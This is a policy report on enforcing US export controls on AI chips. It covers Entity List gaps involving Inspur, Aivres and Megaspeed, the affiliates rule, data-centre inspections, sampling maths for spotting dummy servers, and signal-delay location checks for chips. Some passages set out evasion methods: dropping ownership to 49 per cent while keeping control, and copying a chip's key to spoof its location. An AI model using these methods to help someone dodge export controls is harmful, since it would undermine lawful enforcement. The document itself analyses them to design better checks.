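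A large payment from China may come from an ordinary customer rather than a hidden owner, because data centres often ask tenants to pay in advance. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and took some of their assets as security, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that such prepayments are common. The prepayments make Apex a customer and a creditor, but a customer that has paid billions up front and has a claim on the equipment may have considerable influence over it without owning any shares.

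### How Inspur Systems became Aivres

Former names matter because the main American blacklist, the Entity List, identifies organisations by name. Exports to the more than 3,000 organisations on it need a licence. In March 2023 BIS added Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, which is mostly owned by the Chinese province of Shandong. The US government said Inspur had sought American technology to build military supercomputers.

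Within days, Inspur registered its main business at another building down the road, according to *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Indian Express. A security guard at the building told a reporter that few people worked there and that Inspur was really based in the industrial park down the street. In Silicon Valley, the sign outside Inspur's American subsidiary changed from "Inspur" to "Aivres". American suppliers such as Intel had been selling to an Inspur Group subsidiary that the listing did not cover.

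The listing did not cover the subsidiary because, under a long-standing BIS standard, restrictions on a listed company extended only to foreign entities that were not "legally distinct" from it (DLA Piper, *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates*, 2025). A branch office is part of the company, so the listing covers it, but a subsidiary is a separate legal person that signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, so BIS had to list it separately. An exporter whose software compared the customer's name with the list would find no match, and that result was correct under the rules. In March 2025, two years after listing the parent, BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries, but not Aivres.

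Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records that the Times analysed with the data firm ImportGenius. More than $3 billion of this was for computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The total is more than twice what the buyer in the Supermicro case spent on servers. But nobody has shown that these exports were illegal. The equipment went to data centres and technology firms that serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which could rent chips abroad under the rules as most companies then understood them.

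The trade records name the sender, the recipient and the declared goods. They do not show who logs in to the servers afterwards or whether the servers stayed where they were delivered. The buyer's internal papers can add some detail. ENTER.CO's *Megaspeed* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, lists six contracts under which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought equipment from Aivres. The contracts total about $2.5 billion, but the records include amendments and overlapping transactions, so the true figure may be lower. These documents do not identify the end users either, or show any hardware reaching China.

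Aivres is not on the Entity List, and neither CBS News nor the Times reports that the US government has accused it of anything. Four officials told the Times that federal authorities had begun looking into its business, but the inquiry's status was unclear. Aivres did not respond to either news organisation. An Nvidia spokesman told the Times that Nvidia sells to well-known partners who work with it to make sure sales comply with the export rules.

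### Who owns Aivres now

Reports differ on how much of Aivres belongs to Inspur. According to Asia Times, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit described Aivres as its wholly owned American distributor in an August 2023 report, but its April 2024 annual report no longer mentioned Aivres. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held about a third. Asia Times describes this as a third of Aivres itself, but PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* describes it as a third of Aivres's parent. IBTimes UK cites court filings that call Aivres an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group. Some Chinese commentators claim that China Greatwall Technology, another state-owned company, now has full control, but they cite no announcement.

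Some of these accounts may be correct for different dates. "Subsidiary" normally implies a majority, so the court filings could describe the company before Inspur reduced its stake. The difference between the two versions of the Journal's finding would matter if the parent owned less than all of Aivres. If the parent owned 60 per cent, for example, a third of the parent would amount to a 20 per cent stake in Aivres. It is more important to know who holds the other two-thirds, which the accounts do not identify. The holders could be independent investors, Aivres's managers, or companies that usually vote with Inspur.

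The Times also found a company in China, Maginfra, with no recorded ownership link to Inspur. Founded in 2025, it imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in six months. The customs entries do not describe the chips, but more than 1,500 of the servers were priced like high-end AI machines. Maginfra is government-owned and is down the street from Inspur's headquarters. The legal representative of its parent has held posts at companies affiliated with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners, and former Inspur employees filed many of Maginfra's patents. When a reporter visited Maginfra's listed address, the office appeared deserted.

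Any one of these links could be innocent, since a new server company would naturally hire from a large neighbour. Together they are good evidence that the two companies work closely, but not that Inspur controls Maginfra. Maginfra and Inspur did not respond to the Times. Advanced chips need a licence to enter China whoever owns the importer. Ownership matters here because BIS could be licensing a blacklisted company under another name. According to documents seen by the Times, the Trump administration approved a licence for Maginfra to buy H200s in 2026.

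### Five ways to decide whose company it is

The simplest legal test of a company's nationality is its place of incorporation. A company formed in California is American, whoever owns it. The place of incorporation takes minutes to find, but forming a company is cheap, so a buyer can choose its nationality by forming a company in the country it prefers.

A second test is the location of the company's headquarters, where its managers make decisions. Until November 2025, Nvidia broke down its sales by the customer's billing address, which put 13 per cent of its 2024 sales in China and 18 per cent in Singapore. It then switched to the customer's headquarters, and CBS News reports that this attributed another $7.9 billion of the 2024 sales to companies based in China. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so the switch raised China's share from 13 per cent to about 19 per cent. Sales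 to RiCloud AI still count as American because the test uses the headquarters of the customer, not of its parent.

The most important test for AI chips is where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which BIS published on 31 May 2026, confirms that an exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, even if the company itself is somewhere else. BIS therefore treats a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia or Ireland like the parent in China.

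BIS maintains that the requirement has applied since 17 November 2023, but exporters had reason to doubt it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* recounts that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for the most advanced chips out of its old section of the regulations. Four months later, the government announced that it would not enforce that rule, which left it unclear whether the requirement had lapsed too. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, describes the guidance as closing a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier.

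BIS let data centres that had received such chips without a licence go on using and servicing them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. This is a practical compromise, because BIS would otherwise have had to tell customers in several countries to switch off machines that many had bought in good faith. But it also means that the guidance does little about the chips that Chinese subsidiaries obtained during that year.

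The remaining two tests are actual control and the percentage of the company that somebody owns. Control means the power to make the company's decisions, for example by appointing most of its directors. It comes closest to what officials want to know, but proving it may take shareholder agreements, emails and witnesses. A percentage is much easier to check, and BIS chose a percentage test when it tried to fix the Entity List.

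### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the affiliates rule or the 50 per cent rule. Under the rule, a foreign company at least half-owned by companies on the Entity List faces the same restrictions as its owners, even if BIS has not named it. The rule also covers affiliates of companies on a separate list of military end users, and of some people under financial sanctions.

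The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how to calculate ownership under the rule. The stakes of different listed owners count together, so stakes of 30 and 20 per cent reach the threshold. Ownership through intermediate companies also counts. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but not how much, the exporter must find out or obtain a licence before shipping.

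The rule would remove the advantage of changing a foreign subsidiary's name or moving its office. No official list would be complete, so every exporter would have to research the owners of its foreign customers, making compliance much more expensive. Listed owners could avoid the rule by reducing their stake to 49 per cent, because only ownership counts, not control. American companies are exempt even when a listed company owns all of them.

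The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but on 10 November BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export controls on rare earth minerals. On the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, in line with a two-month extension of the truce, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The rule will return on that date unless BIS acts again. It has been in force for about six weeks, and its future seems to depend more on relations with China than on how well it works.

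While the affiliates rule is suspended, BIS has to name companies one at a time. When it listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, it separately added Apex and five other companies, among them Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, and its Malaysian subsidiary. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. If the rule had been in force, listing Megaspeed alone would have covered any foreign company it owned at least half of. It would not have covered Swiftdata, because restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own.

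### A chain in which the tests disagree

Suppose Bukid Compute, a company formed in the Philippines and managed from Singapore, wants to buy AI servers for a data centre in Manila. All the companies in this example are invented. Keelson Capital of Singapore owns 70 per cent of Bukid. Lantern Holdings of Hong Kong owns 50 per cent of Keelson, and a Tokyo investment firm with no parent owns the other half and appoints most of Keelson's directors. Redwater Group, a Chengdu company on the Entity List, owns 60 per cent of Lantern.

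Redwater's economic share in Bukid is the product of the three stakes:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21 per cent.

The affiliates rule applies the 50 per cent threshold to each link in the chain separately, without multiplying the stakes together. Redwater owns at least half of Lantern, so the rule covers Lantern. Lantern then counts as a restricted owner, and it owns half of Keelson, so the rule covers Keelson too. Keelson owns 70 per cent of Bukid, so Bukid is also covered. A company can therefore be restricted even if the listed group would receive only about a fifth of its profits.

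Now suppose Lantern sells 1 per cent of Keelson to the Tokyo firm and in return receives the right to appoint most of the directors. Redwater's share of Bukid falls to 0.60 × 0.49 × 0.70, or about 20.6 per cent. Because Lantern now owns less than half of Keelson, the affiliates rule no longer covers Bukid, even though Redwater has just gained control of it.

| Test | Lantern has 50% of Keelson; Tokyo firm appoints the board | Lantern has 49% of Keelson and appoints the board |
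|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Philippines | Philippines |
| Bukid's own headquarters | Singapore | Singapore |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent, if the parent is whoever controls | Tokyo | Chengdu |
| Redwater's share, multiplied out | 21% | 20.6% |
| Affiliates rule, when in force | Covers Bukid | Does not cover Bukid |
| Actual control | Tokyo firm | Redwater |

In the first version, the affiliates rule would require a licence and the May 2026 guidance would not. The reverse is true in the second version if "ultimate parent" means the company in control. The term specifies no ownership percentage. An exporter who took it to mean the majority shareholder would still identify the Tokyo firm as the parent, since that firm now owns 51 per cent of Keelson.

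The two rules therefore work better together than alone, and an exporter needs both the shareholder agreement and the list of shareholders. BIS moved some way towards this in its rule of November 2026. According to National Law Review, an exporter should keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them, to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. The licence requirement still depends on headquarters.

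### Chinese-owned companies in America

These rules do little to restrict Aivres or RiCloud AI when they buy chips in the United States. The affiliates rule would not cover Aivres even if Inspur owned all of it, because Aivres is American. The size of Inspur's stake therefore does not matter, though commentary often notes that 33 per cent is below the rule's threshold. The guidance on ultimate parents applies to exports, and delivering a server from one Californian company to another is not an export. The rules would restrict RiCloud AI even less, since CBS News does not report that its parent is on any blacklist.

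When Aivres ships servers abroad, it becomes the exporter, and the tests apply to whoever receives the servers. A Malaysian buyer with a Malaysian parent could pass every test, although since November 2026 most shipments of AI chips to Malaysia have needed a licence regardless. Aivres's own ownership matters under a different prohibition. The Indian Express' reprint explains that US law forbids companies anywhere to buy restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted company. An investigator would have to show that Aivres was buying for Inspur and not for itself.

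Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Times that Aivres operates in the United States with the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur. This is good evidence that the two companies are run as one business, but Aivres could still be choosing its own customers and keeping its own profits. To find out, officials would need records showing who approves its large orders, who finances them, and where the profit goes. They could subpoena those records from Aivres and its American banks. Nvidia could ask for some of them as a condition of "elite" partner status, without having to prove a crime first.

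## Inspecting data centres and finding undeclared ones

Company records can identify the buyer of a server, but somebody usually has to go to the data centre to confirm that the server is there and works. For American exports, this is mostly the job of the BIS officers who carry out end-use checks, and they can only visit addresses they know about. Finding an undeclared data centre takes other methods, such as satellite images and electricity records, which work much better for large sites than for small ones.

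### How an end-use check works

BIS checks some buyers before it decides on a licence and others after the goods have arrived. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure in its review of checks connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The steps are much the same for other destinations.

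A specialist at BIS picks a shipment by searching export records, licence files and intelligence reports. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, arranges a date for the visit. At the site the officer tries to account for the goods and see how the buyer is using them, then recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or misuse. The rating is "unverified" if the officer cannot finish the check, for example because the company refuses access or has no office at the address.

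Of the 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus, 38 ended as unfavourable and 94 as unverified, so about one in five failed to clear the buyer. BIS cites this as evidence that the checks work, and they clearly do find problems. But specialists chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the figure doesn't show how many exports in general are diverted.

The auditors criticised how BIS picks its targets. Eight specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack". One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment. BIS agreed to write better procedures but refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would be arbitrary and would push officers to rush.

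Record-keeping was poor too. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the central file. For seven of these, specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. This matters for data centres because a second inspector needs the serial numbers and photographs from the first visit to tell whether anything has changed.

According to the auditors, officers check less than 1 per cent of exported items each year. In a separate audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) gives the same figure for checks after delivery in China and Hong Kong. BIS fairly objects to the worldwide figure because most American exports, such as farm goods, are harmless or outside its jurisdiction. The share of exported AI servers that an officer has seen would be much more useful.

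### Why the host country has to agree

An American officer has no police powers in Malaysia or Thailand and cannot enter a data centre there, open a server or demand documents without permission. BIS therefore needs the host government to allow the visit and the company to let the officer in.

BIS's leverage comes from the buyer's need for more American goods. It can put a company it was unable to check on its Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions and scrutiny. In October 2022 it extended this pressure to governments. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin restricting the company. By December BIS was finding China more receptive, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). The timing suggests that the threat worked, although the policy penalises companies for their governments' decisions.

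BIS has not always acted when a check could not be verified. Of the 94 unverified checks in the Russia and Belarus audit, only eight led to a place on the Unverified List. In one case, a company did not respond to the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing the company, but BIS did not. Requests for a visit are much less effective if buyers can ignore them with so few consequences.

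Host governments can also inspect data centres under their own laws. Malaysia plans to collect figures on data centres' GPU imports and power use. A Malaysian official who doubted a data centre's figures could have legal powers of entry that an American officer lacks, and would not need an embassy to arrange the visit.

### How many officers there are

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts worldwide, including one in Singapore. The bureau's *ECO* page for that office gives its territory as Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand. On this count, one officer is responsible for all the Southeast Asian countries that have come up in the smuggling cases, as well as Australia and New Zealand, which are several hours' flight away.

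More recent figures are higher. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) said BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and asked for money to raise the number to 65. He did not say how many work in Southeast Asia. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* describes the 40 extra posts as export control officers, so the 25 may be export control officers too. If so, BIS has more than doubled their number since 2025. The new posts may be outside Southeast Asia, however. The Commerce Department's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026), a vacancy notice from May, lists Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul.

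*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a congresswoman's proposal to require at least 30 officers, reports that officers carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. Divided among eleven officers, that is about 127 each, or one every two working days, and those days must also cover travel and all their other duties. The true load is a little lighter because two agents based in the United States also fly out to do checks in countries that no officer covers. At that pace an officer can visit an office, look at some equipment and collect papers, but can hardly spend a week testing servers.

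Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of his leadership, wrote in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff, and asked how many people had left BIS. The workload is likely to grow, because the government has begun to consider licences for sales of H200s to China and, as Morrison Foerster points out, more licensed trade means more licence conditions to monitor.

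### What an inspector can verify

The easiest check is whether the serial number on each server's case matches the invoice. But anyone can move a sticker, as prosecutors say happened with the dummy servers in the Supermicro case. A better check is to switch the server on, read the serial numbers stored in its chips and compare them with the manufacturer's records. If the manufacturer shipped those chips to somebody else, or another inspector has recorded them at a different site, the operator needs to explain why.

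The inspector can also have the server run a standard calculation and time it, which exposes replicas and older or missing chips. The inspector should bring the test program, because one supplied by the operator could display a recorded result.

Electricity records are useful because they cover the time between inspections. The 128-server cluster in Johor imagined earlier would draw about 1.3 megawatts at full load, or 1.5 with cooling. If the bills show an average of 0.4 megawatts for six months, the servers were mostly idle or mostly absent. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as a tenant who has not moved in, but inspectors can ask for the tenant's name. High consumption is weaker evidence that the servers are there, because other machines could be using the power.

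Power readings are also a poor guide to the kind of work a data centre is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to monitor AI hardware, notes that climate simulations and other heavy scientific computing can produce power readings that look like those of AI training. In data centres that cooperated, software that combines power readings with network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

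An inspector can tell from the network cables whether the servers form one cluster and how much data can enter and leave the building. An inspector who finds eight-chip servers with no fast links between them should doubt a claim that the site trains large models. Inspectors cannot identify customers from the cables, since users log in over ordinary encrypted connections, so a data centre can pass every physical test while serving a forbidden user.

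*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips at each site and then install security cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start this immediately with existing technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which they have so far had little reason to do.

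### How many servers to test

An inspector with limited time can test a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests *n* of them. Each test has a chance of 1 − *d* of landing on a real server, so the chance of missing every dummy is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If 20 per cent of the servers are dummies, a test of 20 servers has about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰) of missing them all. If only 2 per cent are dummies, a test of 150 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.98¹⁵⁰). The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, and the time they would take, assuming ten minutes per server.

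| Share of servers that are dummies | Servers to test | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2 |
| 10% | 29 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 2% | 149 | 25 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |

So one person can detect a wholesale fraud in a morning but would need more than a working week to detect the loss of one server in a hundred. If 20 tests find no dummies, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of the servers are fake.

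The size of the site barely changes these numbers unless the inspector tests a large share of the servers. In a hall of 1,000 servers with 20 dummies, an inspector who tests 150 will miss all the dummies 3.7 per cent of the time instead of 4.8, because no machine is tested twice. But at a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, 2 per cent is 250 servers, or 2,000 chips. The licence threshold in the November 2026 rule starts at 750 H100s, well under half that number. An inspector would have to test about 400 servers at such a site to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 750 chips were missing.

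The formula assumes that the inspector chooses servers at random from a complete list, so it no longer applies if the operator suggests a convenient row of racks or keeps one hall off the list. It also assumes that the test always tells a real server from a dummy. If the test catches only half the dummies, the odds of detection at a site with 20 per cent dummies are the same as they would be at a site with 10 per cent and a perfect test. The chance that a sample of 20 servers reveals no dummies then rises from 1 per cent to 12 per cent.

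Finally, the servers must stay where they are until testing is over. Otherwise an operator could show the same real machines twice, in different halls or even at different sites. Inspectors can catch this by recording the chips' own serial numbers and comparing their lists across all sites.

### Announced and surprise visits

BIS normally arranges its checks in advance because it needs consent. The notice gives an honest operator time to find the invoices and have an engineer on hand, but it also gives a dishonest one time to prepare a deception. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly set up their dummies before two separate inspections.

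Advance notice of an inspection does less harm when the test is good. An operator who has shipped 500 servers to China cannot easily get them back within three weeks, and replicas would still fail the test. Notice helps an operator most with things that are quick to change, such as which customers are using the machines or which documents are on file.

Periodic visits on fixed dates have a similar weakness. An annual inspection will eventually catch a permanent loss, but it will miss servers removed in February and returned in November. If inspectors instead drew lots each month, with a one in twelve chance of a visit, they would still come about once a year. They would have a 23 per cent chance of catching a three-month absence and a 65 per cent chance of catching a year-long one. Random visits are therefore better than a fixed schedule at catching short absences but worse at catching long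 ones. An inspectorate could combine the two, with one announced visit a year to go through the records and occasional surprise visits to test a few servers.

Foreign inspectors find it difficult to arrive unexpectedly, because any government or company that has to agree to a visit could also give warning of it. The practical solution is to obtain consent beforehand. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has agreements with many countries that let its inspectors visit on 24 hours' notice or less. BIS could similarly make short-notice access a condition of a licence for AI chips, though it would still need a standing agreement with the host government.

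Inspections by video are cheaper than visits in person but easier to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that operators could stage them or even generate the video with AI, and recommends keeping visits in person for high-risk exports. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using signals from the chips for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up anything suspicious. This would suit an agency with few officers, since they would mostly visit sites where there was a specific reason for doubt.

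### Looking for a site nobody has declared

Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a data centre big enough to train the most advanced models. Rahman cites Epoch AI, which tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images and public documents such as building permits.

The most informative things in the images are outside the building. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units show roughly how much power the operator expects to use. Substations and rows of backup generators give a second estimate, and pictures taken months apart show how far construction has progressed. None of this shows whether the building holds AI chips, ordinary web servers or empty racks.

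Infrared cameras can detect the heat from data centres, and Ansari lists them as a way to find undeclared sites. They are less useful for finding small ones. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites, for example, measure the ground in squares about 100 metres across. Midday sun can deliver around 10 megawatts to a square that size, so a one-megawatt data centre adds little to it. Images taken at night are more useful, though a warm roof could still belong to another kind of building, such as a bakery.

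Paper records can be more specific than pictures. The developer of a site that needs tens of megawatts has to apply to the electricity company for a connection, often years ahead. The construction permits may state the floor area and the number of generators, and they name an applicant, though it may be a new and unknown company. The makers of large transformers, chillers and generators know where they delivered them. A foreign investigator cannot get most of these records if the host government does not want to share them.

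### When a site stops standing out

Researchers have not established a size below which data centres escape notice. Ansari reports that no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other activities for AI training. By the earlier estimate for the servers in the Supermicro case, an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, while an average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts. The last column below is a rough judgement based on these figures.

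| H100s at the site | Power | Equivalent in American homes | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 20 | Fits in a room of an ordinary office |
| 750 | 1.1 megawatts | 900 | Resembles a small factory or a hospital |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 12,000 | Recognisable as a data centre to someone looking for one |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 120,000 | Needs its own high-voltage supply and draws public attention |

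By this estimate, the smallest site that stands out is somewhere between 1 and 15 megawatts, though this also depends on its surroundings. People would notice a 15-megawatt building in a farming district, but in Johor it would be one data centre among many, and the question would be who uses it.

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, was trained in France in 2022 using about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets use. Ansari mentions BLOOM as an example of the distinctive power use of AI training, but only the steadiness of its load, day and night, would have been unusual, and cold stores and cryptocurrency miners also have steady loads.

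False alarms are a serious problem when hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 large electricity customers and five of them are secret AI data centres. A test that catches 95 per cent of the secret sites and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others will produce about 105 suspects, about 100 of them innocent. Investigators would need other information, such as permits or chip deliveries, before visiting sites.

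For this and other reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings, though they would still monitor data centres. They meant this advice for an international agreement in which a government might itself be hiding a site, and it assumes inspectors know where the chips started out. It helps less with the many chips that sellers have already shipped without tracking.

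Owners of smuggled chips in China, by contrast, have no need to hide the building from the local authorities. A single data centre holding all the servers that prosecutors say went to China over a few weeks in 2025 would need around 20 megawatts, making it large enough to see from space. But the servers could be spread among existing Chinese data centres, which look the same from above whether or not the chips inside were smuggled. Satellite images are therefore more useful for checking an agreement to limit AI computing than for enforcing export controls.

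### Many small sites instead of one large one

Newer training methods make slow connections between sites matter less. Separate groups of chips work alone for a while, then share a compressed summary of their changes to the model. In the May 2026 paper on distributed training, Rahman used a simulation to test whether a developer could use these methods to avoid regulation by spreading the work over many sites, each too small to have to register.

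The simulated developer had only ordinary internet connections between sites, and no site was larger than 16 H100-equivalents. That size limit is the strictest registration threshold anyone has proposed, and it comes from Rahman's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours tight limits on AI development. Rahman finds that the developer could still exceed every existing or proposed threshold for training compute. At the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10²⁵ operations, spreading the work across sites costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. At California's threshold of 10²⁶, the hardware alone would cost nearly $4 billion.

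These results are extrapolations. The largest published training run of this kind used about a hundredth of the computing power that Rahman expects to be feasible, and the simulation's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 groups of chips. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ operations.

The models would also be worse than the computing totals suggest. By Rahman's adjustment for quality, the simulated run at California's threshold would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with a fifth as much computing. That smaller amount is about a third of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. This result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that such methods can match current frontier models, although Rahman warns that the adjustment is too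 harsh in milder cases.

The simulation weakens the assumption that inspectors who watch only large sites would see all large training runs. It does not show that anyone is training models across many small sites, and a developer that can lawfully use one large building has good reason to do so. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would reveal scattered training, because the traffic is encrypted and its volume is small. Tracking the chips looks more promising, because a scattered operation wastes computing power and so has to buy more of them. It also needs people to install and repair machines at hundreds or thousands of addresses, and any of those workers might report it.

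## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors are few, and an operator can move a chip the day after they leave. Ping-based location verification automates the routine part of their work. A server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The method can often rule out a whole country, but it can't give the chip's address.

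### From a delay to a distance

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip that holds a private key. The private key is a long secret number, unique to that chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. A check then goes as follows:

1. The landmark server picks a random number (the challenge), sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
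2. The chip signs the challenge and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature comes from the right chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The server has to send a new challenge every time. Otherwise, the operator could record the chip's answer, ship the chip to another continent and replay the answer from a computer near the server.

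Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, the figure from which *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* derives its limits. Let *t* be the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* the distance in kilometres. The message covers the distance twice, so

2*d* ≤ 200*t*, and therefore *d* ≤ 100*t*.

Each millisecond of round-trip delay adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables do not run straight, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. The server should not subtract an allowance for these delays, because an operator could then blame slow equipment for a delay caused by distance. A signing time of 20 milliseconds would add 2,000 km to the limit, so the check is of little use unless the chip signs quickly.

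Signals travel about 200 km a millisecond through ordinary fibre, but nearly 300 km a millisecond over radio links or through a newer hollow fibre. If an operator is rich enough to build a private link, the safe assumption is that the chip could be up to 150 km away for each millisecond of round trip.

### A chip declared in Johor

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks a chip 50 km away, in the Johor cluster imagined earlier. The signal needs at least half a millisecond for the round trip. Routers and signing add delay, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The chip is therefore within 400 km of the server.

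Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds,

and longer over real cables. Even a perfectly straight radio link would need more than 17. The 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. It rules out the rest of China too, since even the island of Hainan, in the far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Reply time | Greatest distance from Singapore, by fibre | Where the chip could be |
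|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | Johor, Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or part of Sumatra |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | Much of South-East Asia, but not China |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | Johor or Shenzhen |
| 60 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Anywhere in China, India or Japan |
| No reply | No limit | Anywhere |

The check cannot distinguish Johor from Singapore or the nearby Indonesian islands. More servers would narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every server's circle, but they would not distinguish between two buildings in the same city.

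Signal delay works well for ruling out China when the chip is far from China. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out that a regulator needs trusted servers close to the chips, which could be hard to arrange in regions prone to smuggling.

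### What an operator can fake

An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther from the server, but nobody can send the correct reply early, because it depends on a random number the server has only just chosen. An operator with a chip in Shenzhen can therefore make it look as if it might be in London, but not as if it is in Johor. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one is weak evidence of anything, since an honest operator may have a bad connection.

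*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that attackers could manipulate network delays. This threatens systems that estimate a chip's most likely position by comparing delays from several servers, because delaying some replies shifts the estimate. Adding delay does not help a smuggler if the regulator clears chips based only on the maximum distance the measured delay allows.

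The check locates the device that signs with the chip's key, which may not be the chip. Someone who copied the key could run the chip in Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Johor to sign the challenges. The computer's replies would be fast and its signatures valid, so the chip would appear to be in Johor.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the key in the chip "unextractable", but GeoComply sells location checks and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A smuggler can have that access for months. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent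 accuracy, though only in small tests.

Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler extracting keys in a laboratory would have to repeat the work 1,024 times for a cluster the size of the one in Johor. A software flaw that exposed keys over the network would be much more serious, because the same attack could work on every chip of that model.

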